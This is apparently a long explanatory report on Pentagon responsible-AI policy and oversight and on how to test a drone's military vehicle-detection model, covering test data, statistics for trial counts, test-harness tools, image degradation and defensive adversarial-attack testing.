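The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined how far the department had put its principles into practice. GAO's report, *Artificial Intelligence* (GAO-27-107837, 14 October 2026), describes a 2022 plan, the Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway, that divided the work into 64 lines of effort. CDAO records listed 29 as unfinished in April 2026, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). The other 35, or 55 per cent, were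 finished after almost four years.

Between June and August 2025, GAO surveyed ten parts of the department about one AI project each. They were the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force and Marine Corps, two intelligence agencies, the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, Special Operations Command and Cyber Command. The projects included automatic target recognition and AI agents. GAO asked about the six "tenets" from a 2021 memo. These turn the five ethical principles into tasks for the organisation, such as governance, building users' trust, validating requirements and training staff.

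| Answer | Out of ten |
|---|---|
| Had set up oversight bodies in guidance, or begun to | 9 |
| Had taken steps in guidance to set up oversight activities | 7 |
| Expected continuous monitoring of the system's outputs after deployment | 7 |
| Did not know whether there would be continuous monitoring | 3 |
| Had identified risks in operational use | 6 |
| Had no requirements that matched a responsible-AI tenet | 4 |

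The four projects without matching requirements are the most worrying for testers, who test against requirements. The systems may still be safe. A project could require high recall in every terrain without anyone connecting that to a tenet. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, also told Eisner that some projects were at an early stage. The six teams that had found risks may be doing better than the four that had not, since a team that never looks for risks will find none. The three uncertain answers about monitoring suggest that nobody on those projects was clearly responsible for it.

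GAO cautioned that the ten projects cannot represent the whole department, which had reported 378 AI uses by February 2026 and probably had more. The survey also came before the department redefined responsible AI in January 2026.

The study's findings on staffing and coordination help explain the gaps. A 2023 memo authorised ten responsible-AI posts at the CDAO, including one for an ethicist. Seven were vacant, and officials thought it unlikely that they would fill them during the office's restructuring. The council that coordinates responsible-AI work across the department did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and it still has no charter setting out its duties or how often it meets. Officials blamed competing work, including a toolkit for generative AI.

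Some teams could not have used the tools even with more help. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog post quoting the study, reports that a Marine Corps respondent had no access to responsible-AI tools on classified systems. An Air Force respondent said that suppliers' models came with too little information about their data and algorithms. The brigade would face the same problem if its supplier kept the training footage secret.

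GAO recommended that the department give the council a charter and deal with the staff shortage. The department agreed, but a GAO representative told Eisner that it had done neither by 22 October.

### Whether checklists change anything

Critics can argue that such toolkits produce paperwork without changing the systems. The GAO survey gives this some support. Nine of the ten organisations were writing oversight bodies into guidance, but four of the ten projects had no requirement that matched a tenet. The toolkit's questions can also be easy to satisfy. For example, a team asked whether there is a process for rolling back or stopping the system could answer yes and cite a procedure that nobody has ever tried.

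The toolkit's defenders reply that the questions build good habits. CSIAC's *The DoD's Approach to Responsible AI and the RAI Toolkit* (2024), a Defense Department webinar, describes checklists as prompts that create "muscle memory" for assessing risk. The CDAO also argues that responsible AI is not an impediment, because troops will make more use of systems they have reason to trust. These arguments come from the toolkit's promoters, but the questions can lead a team to make checks it would otherwise have skipped. One question is whether any class is underrepresented in the data and whether the data matches the conditions of use. Answering it honestly would have revealed the shortage of woodland footage in the brigade's test set before anyone trained or approved the model.

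A checklist is most likely to change a system if a team has to answer with evidence and a bad answer can stop a release. The rollback question would become a test if the team had to restore the previous version and record how long that took. The toolkit has gates, but projects can ignore them or set lenient thresholds. Directive 3000.09 is somewhat stricter for autonomous weapons, whose developers must show that they have plans to follow the ethical principles. For other systems, the GAO findings show that the department has barely staffed the method, so those findings are weak evidence that the method itself fails.

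### The new meaning of responsible AI

A strategy memo from the Department of War (2026), dated 9 January, redefined "responsible AI". In a section presented as "Hard-Nosed Realism" in place of "Utopian Idealism", Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth barred models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers. He also ordered the department to use models free from usage policies (AI companies' rules on what customers may do with their products) that might limit lawful military applications. He gave the CDAO 90 days to produce benchmarks for "model objectivity" and required contracts for AI services to include "any lawful use" wording within 180 days.

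The memo does not repeal or even mention the five principles, but it orders the CDAO to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the new strategy. Defense One (2026) reported that the strategy treats responsible AI as one of the "blockers" to eliminate, but the memo's own list of blockers includes testing and certification, not responsible AI. Even so, a new board can waive requirements that do not come from legislation, so it may be able to waive the principles, which are department policy.

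The department added instructions for buyers on 20 October 2026. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes a memo from John Tenaglia, who oversees the department's contracting policy, on two rules that President Trump set for language models in 2025. "Truth-seeking" means a model answers factual questions truthfully and acknowledges uncertainty where information is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" means the model is nonpartisan, and developers do not deliberately build in partisan judgments unless users ask for them or can readily see them. The memo includes three templates, for choosing what suppliers must disclose, for requests for bids, and for contracts. Compliance is mandatory, though each part of the department can adapt the wording to the risk.

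*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, a White House budget office memo (Vought, 2025), sets out the evidence that suppliers must give agencies. They must provide at least their acceptable use policy, summary documents such as model cards, guidance for users, and a way to report bad outputs. Agencies can also ask for the results of bias tests. But Vought tells agencies to avoid, where practicable, making suppliers disclose sensitive technical data such as a model's trained parameters, which operational testers should be able to obtain under Manual 5000.101. He exempts national security systems but encourages agencies to apply the rules to them too, and still refers readers to the 2022 Pathway for those systems.

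The case for the 2020 principles is that they cover the ways a system can hurt people or fail its users, whatever kind of AI it contains. As the drone example shows, a programme can turn most of the principles into numerical targets. But this takes time and staff, and because the principles are vaguely worded, a programme can choose targets that are easy to meet.

Supporters of the 2026 definition can argue that a model that refuses a lawful order may fail a unit when it is needed most. They can also argue that the law and elected governments, not a supplier, should decide what the armed forces do, and that intelligence analysts need answers without a political slant. The weakness is that a model can perform badly at a lawful use, and a supplier may restrict that use because it knows the model is unreliable there.

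As a test criterion, "any lawful use" would become a maximum refusal rate, such as ten refusals in 1,000 tasks that military lawyers have judged lawful. Testers would also need a set of unlawful requests, because a model that never refused would get a perfect score on the lawful tasks. The strategy sets no criterion for the unlawful requests. Deciding which requests are lawful would take at least as much judgment as applying the old principles, since the same request can be lawful in one situation and unlawful in another.

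Testers could check truth-seeking by mixing questions that have known answers with questions that have none, and counting how often the model admits uncertainty. This overlaps with the older principles, under which a system should recognise the limits of its competence. To test neutrality, Vought suggests pairs of prompts on political topics. A tester might request the best argument for each side of 200 disputes and compare the refusals. Results could still be hard to score because the rules are vague. EPIC (2026), a privacy group, and three other organisations urged the agency that writes civilian contract terms to drop the "unbiased AI" requirements as ill-defined. The two rules can also conflict. If the evidence favours one side of a dispute, a truthful model will not treat both sides alike, so a programme has to decide beforehand which rule prevails.

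None of these tests would detect that an image model mistakes tractors for tanks. The brigade would still have to take nearly all the criteria for its drone from the 2020 principles.

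## Building test data and choosing how many tests to run

A model's measured recall depends on the test images. Testers need images that represent the operating conditions, and enough of them that a good score is unlikely to be luck.

The Department of Defense manual distinguishes four datasets. Developers train the model on a training set and adjust its settings with a validation set. They share a third set with testers to check the finished model. Only the testers hold the fourth, the independent test set, which can't share any instances with the other three. It should include examples that resemble the training data, examples that don't, and erroneous inputs, and it should grow over time.

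Including unfamiliar examples in the test data can change the results a great deal. *The Impact of Synthetic Data on Object Detection Model Performance* (2025) reports tests of a detector trained only on real images. The detector's average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that reflects both false detections and missed objects, was 0.643 on test images similar to its training data and 0.466 on images from new conditions.

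### Listing the conditions and sampling the rare ones

Testers start by listing the factors that could affect the model and dividing each into levels. For the brigade's drone, the list might be:

| Factor | Four levels |
|---|---|
| Terrain | Open farmland, farmyards, woodland edge, dense woodland |
| Ground | Dry, muddy, patchy snow, full snow |
| Drone's height | 300–475 m, 475–650 m, 650–825 m, 825–1,000 m |
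| Camera angle | Straight down, steep, medium, shallow |
| Light | Overcast, high sun, low sun ahead, low sun behind |
| Air | Clear, haze, rain, falling snow |
| Vehicle | Tank, troop carrier, self-propelled gun, air-defence vehicle |
| Concealment | None, branches, netting, netting with a decoy nearby |
| Movement | Parked, slow, fast, turning |
| Camera | Clean, dirty, vibrating, weak video link |

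Some of these divisions are arbitrary because they split a continuous quantity, such as height, into bands. If the model fails only below 350 metres, good results from the rest of the lowest band could hide the problem. Testers should record the exact height at which each image was taken so that they can divide the range differently later.

The Acquisition Innovation Research Center's *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation for AI/ML, Autonomous, and Evolving Systems* (2024) describes a method, first developed for Project Maven, for finding which factors matter most. Researchers repeated the experiment on RarePlanes, a public collection of overhead images of aircraft. They trained 31 small detectors, each on data that left out one level of one factor, such as a single season. Leaving out levels of image resolution, type of landscape or hour of day significantly affected both precision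 and recall. Season significantly affected only recall, and a random factor added as a control had no significant effect. The same factors may not matter for tanks filmed from a drone, so the brigade would have to repeat the experiment, which requires the supplier's training data and a new model for every level.

Rare conditions need more test images than a random sample would provide. If netted vehicles in full snow make up 1 per cent of the vehicles the drone will see, a random sample of 5,000 would include about 50 of them. A measured recall of 80 per cent on those 50 would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. With 500 of them, the margin would be 3.5 points.

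The testers then have to correct for the oversampling. If the model finds 70 per cent of those 500 vehicles and 93 per cent of the other 4,500, its raw score is 90.7 per cent. Weighted by how often each condition occurs, its expected recall is

0.99 × 93 + 0.01 × 70 = 92.8 per cent

The commander needs both the weighted average and the 70 per cent.

The test set also needs many scenes without any vehicles. A model trained on too many pictures of an object may detect it where there is none. The Department of Defense guidebook calls this fault "giraffing", after models that report giraffes in pictures that contain none.

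### Keeping test data away from developers

Developers commonly set aside 10 to 30 per cent of their data for testing, according to the guidebook. How they divide the data matters more than the percentage. Consecutive video frames are almost identical, so if a developer assigns frames at random, most test frames will have a near-duplicate in the training set. The model can then score well by memorising particular vehicles and fields. This is a form of leakage, in which information from the test data reaches the model during development. The manual's ban on instances common to both sets doesn't clearly prevent it, since two consecutive frames are arguably different instances.

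The brigade should therefore assign whole flights to either the training set or the test set, and preferably whole locations and individual vehicles too. Testers can look for leakage by comparing dates, coordinates and vehicle numbers, and using software to find near-duplicate images. If the supplier withholds its training footage, testers can film new scenes after training has ended, under conditions similar to those in the old test set. A much lower score on the new footage would suggest leakage, although an unnoticed difference between the old and new footage could also explain it.

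Information also leaks through the scores. Suppose a supplier submits 20 versions of the model, each with a true recall of 90 per cent, and testers run each on 500 vehicles. If the versions' errors are unrelated, the best score will average about 92.5 per cent, enough to pass the brigade's threshold of 92. Versions of one model usually make similar mistakes, which reduces the effect but doesn't remove it. Testers can limit the leak by reporting only pass or fail, and by keeping some footage for a single final test.

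### Checking the labels

Testers score a model against labels, and errors in those labels can make the model look worse than it is. Suppose 3 per cent of the objects labelled as armoured vehicles are really tractors. A model that finds 95 per cent of the real armoured vehicles and ignores nearly all the tractors will score about 92 per cent.

Missing labels can have the opposite effect. Suppose footage shows 1,000 armoured vehicles, but labellers overlook 100 that are well hidden. The model finds 850 of the 900 labelled vehicles and 20 of the hidden ones. Its measured recall is 850 ÷ 900, or 94 per cent, but its true recall is 870 ÷ 1,000, or 87 per cent. The testers would also count the 20 hidden vehicles it found as false marks. This kind of error is hard to notice because people and models often miss the same vehicles.

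At least two people should label each scene without seeing each other's work or the model's output, and a third should settle disagreements. Labellers who start from the model's marks to save time will tend to repeat its mistakes. The National Academies committee listed trained labellers, who know both the labelling software and the kind of data, among the key components of an AI system's infrastructure. Even trained labellers will miss vehicles that are hidden from view, so on exercises the brigade should fit satellite trackers to the vehicles and compare the labels with the positions the trackers record.

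Labels can be accurate but omit features that matter to the mission. For example, if they distinguish tanks from trucks but don't record netting, testers can't calculate recall for netted vehicles. The guidebook therefore recommends checking that labels cover every such feature. It expects testers to insist on approving any data reserved for independent tests, but in February 2025 the department had not yet published guidance on how to approve it.

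### Covering combinations of conditions

Ten factors with four levels each give the brigade 4<sup>10</sup>, or 1,048,576, combinations. Some are impossible, such as falling snow with high sun, but far too many remain to film. Combinatorial testing reduces the number by covering every combination of a few factors at a time instead of all ten at once.

A smaller example shows how it works. Three factors with two levels each give eight combinations, but four tests are enough to include every pair of levels:

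| Test | Terrain | Air | Vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Farmland | Clear | Uncovered |
| 2 | Farmland | Haze | Netted |
| 3 | Woodland | Clear | Netted |
| 4 | Woodland | Haze | Uncovered |

The four tests cover woodland with haze, haze with netting, and woodland with netting, but none has a vehicle under netting in hazy woodland. A model that fails only on that combination would pass all four.

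Mathematicians call such a table a covering array. The brigade's ten factors form 45 pairs, each with 16 pairs of levels, for a total of 720 pairs of levels. One test covers 45 of them, so at least 16 tests are necessary. The true minimum is higher, because *On the Structure of Small Strength-2 Covering Arrays* (Meagher, Naserasr and colleagues, 2019) shows that even seven four-level factors need at least 21 tests. Colbourn (2013) gives an array of 26 tests that covers every pair for 15 such factors, and the brigade can use any ten of its columns. The minimum number of tests needed to cover every pair of levels is therefore between 21 and 26, out of more than a million possible combinations.

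The case for testing only pairs of conditions comes from ordinary software. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) found that one or two conditions triggered more than 70 per cent of the documented failures in a web browser and a web server, and that no failure needed more than six. Pairwise tests could still miss the remaining failures. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, a guide from the US standards institute, recommends covering all combinations of four to six factors for strong assurance. The brigade's 26 tests would cover at most 3,120 of the 7,680 possible three-way combinations, or 41 per cent.

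Many software faults are deterministic, so a single test of the combination that triggers one will reveal it. Image recognisers are harder to test because a machine-learning model may fail on only some examples of a combination. The brigade's earlier model found 72 per cent of vehicles in woodland, so a single woodland test would have had a 72 per cent chance of missing the problem. Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025) note that how often a combination appears in training data also affects what the model learns. In their pilot study of several simpler machine-learning methods, an imbalance in the data sometimes raised performance and sometimes lowered it, and adding more data did not always remove the effect.

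The brigade can deal with this by repeating the array with different vehicles and places. A hundred repetitions, or 2,600 tests, would give at least 100 examples of every pair. Finding the footage is harder, because testers can't set the terrain and weather in existing images as they would set options in software. As the Acquisition Innovation Research Center notes, they have to select images that match the rows of the array, and some rows may have no match in the archive. The brigade can then film the missing combinations.

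Evidence that coverage improves tests of image recognisers is still limited. Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, used coverage to select test sets that were harder for a model, but their images were handwritten digits. Coverage also can't reveal a problem with a factor that nobody listed. The average score over a covering array doesn't predict performance in the field, because the array includes rare and common conditions about equally often. The brigade therefore still needs a weighted sample to estimate recall.

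### How many trials without a failure are enough

Some functions should almost never fail. Suppose the brigade wants to show that the drone's "off" command fails less than once in 100 uses. Let *p* be the probability of failure in one trial. If the trials are independent, the probability of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The testers want a system that fails at the limit of 1 per cent to have no more than a 5 per cent chance of passing:

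(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) ≤ ln(0.05). Since ln(1 − *p*) is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality:

*n* ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − *p*)

For *p* = 0.01, the right-hand side is 298.1, so the brigade needs 299 trials without a failure. A convenient approximation is 3 ÷ *p*.

| Claimed failure rate | Failure-free trials for 95 per cent confidence | Days at ten live trials a day |
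|---|---|---|
| Below 10 per cent | 29 | 3 |
| Below 5 per cent | 59 | 6 |
| Below 1 per cent | 299 | 30 |
| Below 0.1 per cent | 2,995 | 300 |

Software can send an "off" command 2,995 times overnight, but few units could spend 300 days on live trials. A claimed failure rate of 0.1 per cent based on a two-week field exercise is therefore very unlikely to have enough live evidence to support it.

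"95 per cent confidence" describes the test procedure, which a system with a failure rate of 1 per cent or more would pass at most one time in 20. It doesn't mean that this particular system has a 95 per cent chance of having a failure rate below 1 per cent.

A good system can also fail this test. One that fails once in 1,000 uses, a tenth of the claimed rate, has a 26 per cent chance of at least one failure in 299 trials. The brigade could plan a longer test that permits one failure, which takes 473 trials for the same claim and confidence, but it has to choose that plan in advance. If testers start with 299 trials and extend to 473 only after seeing a failure, a system with a 1 per cent failure rate will pass about 7.6 per cent of the time instead of 5 per cent.

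Recall needs a different calculation, because everyone expects the model to miss some vehicles. For a measured recall *r* on *n* independent vehicles, the 95 per cent margin of error is about

1.96 × √(*r*(1 − *r*) ÷ *n*)

In the brigade's first test, the model found 92.8 per cent of 5,000 vehicles, with a margin of error of 0.7 percentage points. The result appears safely above the 92 per cent threshold, provided that the 5,000 vehicles are independent.

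### Why 10,000 frames can be worth 481

Frames from the same video clip show the same vehicle, weather and background. If the model misses a tank in one frame, it will probably miss it in the next, so the second frame adds little information.

Statisticians measure this similarity with a correlation, ρ. At zero, results within a clip are no more alike than results from different clips. At one, every frame in a clip gives the same result. Suppose each clip has *m* frames and the result for one frame has variance σ². The variance of a clip's total is the sum of the frames' own variances and the covariances between them:

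*m*σ² + *m*(*m* − 1)ρσ² = *m*σ² × [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ]

If the frames were independent, the variance would be just *m*σ². The correlation has therefore multiplied it by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, and dividing the number of frames by this factor gives the number of independent frames that would be equally informative. For 10,000 frames from 100 clips of 100 frames, with a correlation of 0.2:

10,000 ÷ (1 + 99 × 0.2) = 10,000 ÷ 20.8 ≈ 481

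Longer clips would hardly help, because with 100 clips and a correlation of 0.2, the equivalent number of independent frames cannot exceed 500 (100 ÷ 0.2), however many frames each clip contains. One frame from each of 1,000 unrelated clips would provide about twice as much information as the 10,000 frames and take far less time to label.

Suppose the brigade's 5,000 vehicles came from 250 clips with 20 vehicles in each, again with a correlation of 0.2. They would be statistically equivalent to about 1,042 independent vehicles, and the margin of error would grow from 0.7 to 1.6 points. The true recall on that mix of terrain could plausibly be as low as 91.2 per cent. Even with enough woodland footage, the test would not have shown that the model met its threshold.

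Testers can estimate the correlation from a trial run by comparing how much results vary within clips and between them. If the model makes no errors, there is no variation to measure, so a cautious tester would count each clip as one trial. By the zero-failure formula, 100 clips without an error show only that the model would make errors in fewer than 3 per cent of similar clips, even if the 100 clips contain 10,000 frames. The clips must also be independent of one another, which is doubtful if the brigade filmed them all on one afternoon.

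### Scarce, secret and synthetic data

The brigade may have very few images of new enemy equipment. If it has 12 images of a new vehicle, each from a separate sighting, and the model finds the vehicle in all of them, the zero-failure formula supports only the claim that the miss rate is below 22 per cent. If all 12 images show the same captured vehicle in the same yard, they support a much weaker claim.

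The best images may also be classified, because they would reveal what a sensor can see. Labellers and testers then need security clearances, and the supplier's engineers may not be allowed to see the failures they have to fix. The testers could describe the problem to them in general terms, or reproduce it with unclassified footage of friendly vehicles. They should report the scores on classified and unclassified images separately.

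Synthetic images, which software generates or alters, can fill the gaps. The Department of Defense manual allows them in the independent test set, and the National Academies committee considered them key where real data are scarce or too difficult to collect. *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues, 2026) reviews their uses for two European defence research institutes. In one study it cites, adding many simulated images of military vehicles to a small real set improved detection, and more varied simulations improved it further. This evidence is about training, but if developers need fewer real images, the brigade can reserve more of them for the test set.

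In testing, synthetic images are most useful for controlled comparisons. Testers can take one scene, add snow, then netting, then a low sun, and see which change makes the model fail. Real footage rarely allows this, because the weather, the light and the enemy's behaviour tend to change together. But a model that fails on synthetic snow may be reacting to how the software draws it rather than to snow itself. According to the Department of Defense guidebook, neither developers nor operators usually know in advance which patterns in the data a model will rely on, so an image that looks real to a person may lack some of those patterns.

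There is little direct evidence on how well synthetic test results predict real ones, and it is mixed. *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?* (2025) compares how the detector Grounding DINO performs on real objects lying in roads and on generated objects inserted into the same kind of scene. The detector did about as well on both when measured by the area under the precision–recall curve. But its average precision fell to 19 per cent on the generated objects and its average recall to 33 per cent. A tester could therefore have judged the synthetic test a good or a poor substitute, depending on the measure. The experiment also used civilian street scenes, so it is weak evidence about military targets such as tanks under trees.

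The brigade would have to check its own synthetic images. The guidebook suggests principal components analysis, a statistical method that finds the main ways images in a set differ from one another. If it gives very different results for the real and synthetic sets, the synthetic images probably have a flaw. Similar results are less informative, because the model may rely on a detail that the analysis ignores.

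A more direct check is to compare the model's scores in conditions where the brigade has both real and synthetic images. Suppose recall is 98 per cent on real images of open farmland and 97 per cent on synthetic ones, but 72 per cent on real images of woodland and 88 per cent on synthetic ones. The synthetic trees are evidently too easy to see through. The brigade therefore could not use a synthetic score of 85 per cent to support a claim about recall in snowy woodland, where it has no real footage. A low synthetic score would still be useful, because it would give the brigade a reason to film snowy woodland first.

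## Automated testing of image-recognition models

A test harness is software that connects a model to test data, runs the tests, scores the outputs and records the results. The CDAO's Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC) supplies harness tools for image models. CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of AI Enabled Capabilities*, a presentation from about early 2024, describes JATIC as a set of Python libraries for testing models in isolation, starting with models that classify images or detect objects in them. The office chose this stage of testing because the same tools can serve many missions, while later stages need experts on each mission.

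Suppose the supplier of the brigade's drone delivers a new version of its model, retrained on more woodland footage. The testers have reserved video that represents the brigade's area, and they want to run all the tests overnight.

### Connecting the model and the data

Models differ in the images they accept and how they return results. If a force had five models and eight test tools, connecting every model to every tool would take 40 pieces of software. With a common interface, it would take 13, one for each model and one for each tool.

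JATIC's *MAITE (Modular AI Trustworthy Engineering)* provides an interface for testing image-recognition models. A short piece of code called a wrapper passes images to the model and returns each detected object as a box, a class such as "tank", and a confidence score. A second wrapper supplies each image with its true boxes and with metadata, such as the terrain and the drone's height. MAITE requires only that each wrapper has the right functions, so the supplier doesn't have to rebuild the model to use MAITE.

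A wrapper can meet that requirement and still be wrong. Some models describe a box by two opposite corners, and others by its centre, width and height. If the wrapper reads one format as the other, the harness may run without an error and report that a good model found almost nothing. The brigade should first run the harness on ten images whose scores the testers have worked out by hand.

JATIC also has tools for checking the data. One library compares datasets for similarity, drift and complexity. Terminus divides data into training, validation and test sets while keeping subgroups balanced. RealLabel uses a model's outputs to find labels that may be wrong. If the model marks a tank where the labels show none, a person rechecks the image. RealLabel can't flag a well-hidden tank that both the labellers and the model missed, so the brigade still needs satellite trackers on its exercise vehicles.

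### Scoring the marks

Precision and recall depend on what counts as a correct detection. Testers usually measure how well a predicted box matches the true box by intersection over union, which is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. They commonly count a detection as correct if this value is at least 0.5 and the predicted class is right.

Suppose a vehicle fills a box of 40 by 20 pixels, and the model's box is the correct size but five pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 35 × 20 = 700 pixels and cover 900 in total, so the overlap is 0.78. From near the drone's maximum height, the same vehicle fills only 12 by 6 pixels. A five-pixel error then leaves 42 shared pixels out of 102. The overlap is 0.41, and the harness counts a false mark and a missed vehicle. On the ground the error is about three metres, which may not matter to the artillery. The brigade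 could reasonably set a lower overlap for small boxes, provided it does so before the run.

The model's confidence threshold matters too. A low threshold finds more vehicles and produces more false marks. Average precision summarises the results across all thresholds. The harness sorts the marks from most to least confident and recalculates precision and recall after each one. Suppose a test has four vehicles and the model makes five marks:

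| Mark, by confidence | Correct? | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 2 | Yes | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 3 | No | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 4 | Yes | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 5 | No | 0.60 | 0.75 |

Each correct mark raises recall by 0.25. Multiplying each rise by the precision at that point gives

0.25 × 1.00 + 0.25 × 1.00 + 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.69

The fourth vehicle adds nothing to the average precision because the model never detected it. Mean average precision is the average of this score over all classes, such as tanks and troop carriers. It is useful for comparing models, but an analyst works at one confidence threshold, so the brigade also needs to know the model's precision and recall at that threshold.

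A high score means little if the labels aren't independent of the model. HEART's *DoD Tutorial*, which shows testers how to use one of the JATIC tools on drone images, reports a perfect mean average precision of 1. The test uses five images and treats the model's own most confident detections as the correct boxes. The result shows that the wrapper and the scoring code work together, but it doesn't measure how well the model finds trucks or people.

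Calibration error measures whether confidence scores deserve belief. The harness groups marks by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and the share correct in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of marks. Suppose 600 marks have an average confidence of 95 per cent and 90 per cent of them are correct, while 400 have an average of 70 per cent and only half are correct:

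0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 20 = 11 percentage points

The Air Force's missile-recognition program reported 90 per cent confidence when it was right about 25 per cent of the time, a gap of about 65 points. But a low calibration error doesn't make a model useful. A model that gave every mark 60 per cent confidence and was right 60 per cent of the time would have no calibration error, yet its scores wouldn't help an analyst decide which marks to check first. Calibration error also ignores vehicles that the model never marked.

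### Why most alarms can be false

The brigade limits false marks per flight hour because precision, the share of marks that are correct, falls sharply when targets are rare. Precision can be even lower in a wide-area search, where perhaps one image in 1,000 shows a target. Suppose a detector searches aerial images cut into square tiles, and one tile in 1,000 shows a target. If it finds 95 per cent of targets and raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of empty tiles, only about 9 per cent of its alarms will be correct.

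Over 100,000 tiles that contain 100 targets, the results would be:

- True alarms: 100 × 0.95 = 95
- False alarms: 99,900 × 0.01 = 999
- Precision: 95 ÷ (95 + 999) = 8.7 per cent

More than nine alarms in ten are false. Better recall would hardly change this, because a detector that found all 100 targets would still have a precision of only 9.1 per cent. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.095 per cent. By the zero-failure formula, showing that the rate was that low would require testing about 3,150 independent empty tiles with no false alarms.

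The detector may still be useful. An analyst who spends ten seconds on each tile would need 278 hours to look at all 100,000 but only three hours to check the 1,094 alarms, although this would miss five targets. A force that fired artillery at every alarm without checking it first would shell 999 places that contained no target.

### Breaking down the results and degrading the images

The harness uses the metadata to calculate results for each condition. Suppose the new model finds 98 per cent of vehicles on open farmland, 97 in farmyards, 94 at the woodland edge and 90 in dense woodland. If those places hold 30, 10, 35 and 25 per cent of the brigade's targets, overall recall is 94.5 per cent. When the testers break the results down by pairs of conditions, they find that recall in dense woodland with patchy snow is only 71 per cent.

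The testers shouldn't report the low result for vehicles in snowy woodland as a proven weakness yet. The brigade's ten factors produce 720 pairs of levels. If the testers flag every pair whose result has a less than 5 per cent chance of being that low by luck, they should expect about 36 false warnings even from a model with no weak pairs. They should film more vehicles in snowy woodland and test the model on that footage separately.

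The breakdown can also show whether a programme needs a better model or better data. *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (2026) compares models for detecting drones in thermal video. Even the best configurations missed more than 40 per cent of the targets, and training data made more difference than the model's design or size. Detection was also worse during thermal crossover, when an object and its background are at nearly the same temperature. A programme that had only the overall score might buy a larger model when it needed footage from dawn and dusk.

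Testers won't have footage of every camera fault, but software can degrade good images to imitate the faults. *Raw Imagery Impacting Your AI* (2026) does this in three steps. It blurs the image as the lens and detector would, changes how much ground each pixel covers, then adds noise. The order follows the path of the light. If a tester added noise first, the blur would smooth much of it away and make the test too easy.

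The noise also has to vary with brightness. The method assumes that its variance rises in a straight line with the signal, for example

variance = 4 + 0.1 × brightness

The noise then has a standard deviation of about 4.9 for a bright pixel with a value of 200, or 2 per cent of the signal, and about 2.2 for a dark pixel with a value of 10, or 22 per cent. Noise therefore obscures a vehicle in the shade of trees more than one in a sunny field, and a test that added the same proportion of noise everywhere would not reproduce this difference.

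JATIC's tool for this job is the Natural Robustness Toolkit (NRTK). Its developer, Kitware, says on its *CDAO JATIC* page that the toolkit offers validated degradations for specific sensors. The brigade would still have to check them for its own camera, for instance by smearing mud on a lens and comparing the footage with the simulated version.

Testers should track several measures, because degraded images can affect one measure more than another. *Enhancing Maritime Situational Awareness through End-to-End Onboard Raw Data Analysis* (2024) found that blur and noise both made ship detection in satellite images worse, and that blur hurt precision more than recall, so a tester who tracked only recall would have underestimated the effect of blur. Noise also sharply reduced accuracy in *WiSE-OD* (2025), a benchmark for infrared detectors.

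Some kinds of image can't be simulated from others. Shuvo, Panth and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of Military Detection Using Drone Imagery Across Multiple Visual Spectrums*, created grey-scale, thermal, night-vision and obscured datasets to test detectors of military objects. But an ordinary photograph edited to look thermal doesn't record temperature, so it can't show whether a tank with a cold engine would blend into the ground.

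Suppose the brigade's model has a recall of 94.5 per cent on clean images, 93 per cent with one pixel of blur, 81 per cent with two and 55 per cent with three. The camera's specification allows two pixels of blur. Because recall drops sharply after one pixel, the engineers can either retrain the model or demand a better lens.

### Attacking the model

An enemy can look for changes to an image that are unlikely to occur naturally. IBM's *Hardened Extension of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (HEART)* lets testers simulate such attacks on a model connected through MAITE. In a white-box attack the tester knows the model's parameters, and in a black-box attack the tester can only submit images and see the results. White-box attacks give a better idea of the worst case, which is another reason for the brigade to secure access to the parameters in its contract.

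One common white-box attack is projected gradient descent. The software calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the model's error, then adjusts every pixel's value slightly in the direction that increases the error. If the total change to a pixel exceeds a set limit, the software reduces it to that limit. Repeating these steps can ruin the output while the picture looks the same to a person. Another kind of attack puts all the changes into one patch, which an enemy could print and lay on a vehicle. A third, called denial of service, makes the model report so many objects that processing slows down or stops.

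Part 3 of HEART's *DoD Tutorial* reports results for the same five drone images. Projected gradient descent reduced mean average precision from 1 to 0.085, and the model labelled signs and trucks as snowboards. Compressing the attacked images before passing them to the model raised the score to 0.274, because compression removes some fine detail and with it some of the attack.

This is weak evidence for the defence. The sample is tiny, and the software designed the attack against the undefended model because it couldn't calculate gradients through the compression. An enemy who knew about the compression could choose an attack that survives it. The tutorial goes on to try a patch, and several detections disappear. The brigade would also need to run the compressed version on clean images, since compression removes details of real tanks too.

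Attack tests and degradation tests can't replace each other. *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations* (2022) cites Hendrycks and Dietterich's finding that networks able to resist deliberate attacks were not necessarily robust to natural changes.

### Finding what drives an output

When the model makes a mistake, testers can use a saliency map to see which parts of the image contributed to it. Kitware's Explainable AI Toolkit (XAITK) makes these maps. One method, which needs no access to the model's parameters, hides different parts of the image, reruns the model each time, and records how much its confidence changes.

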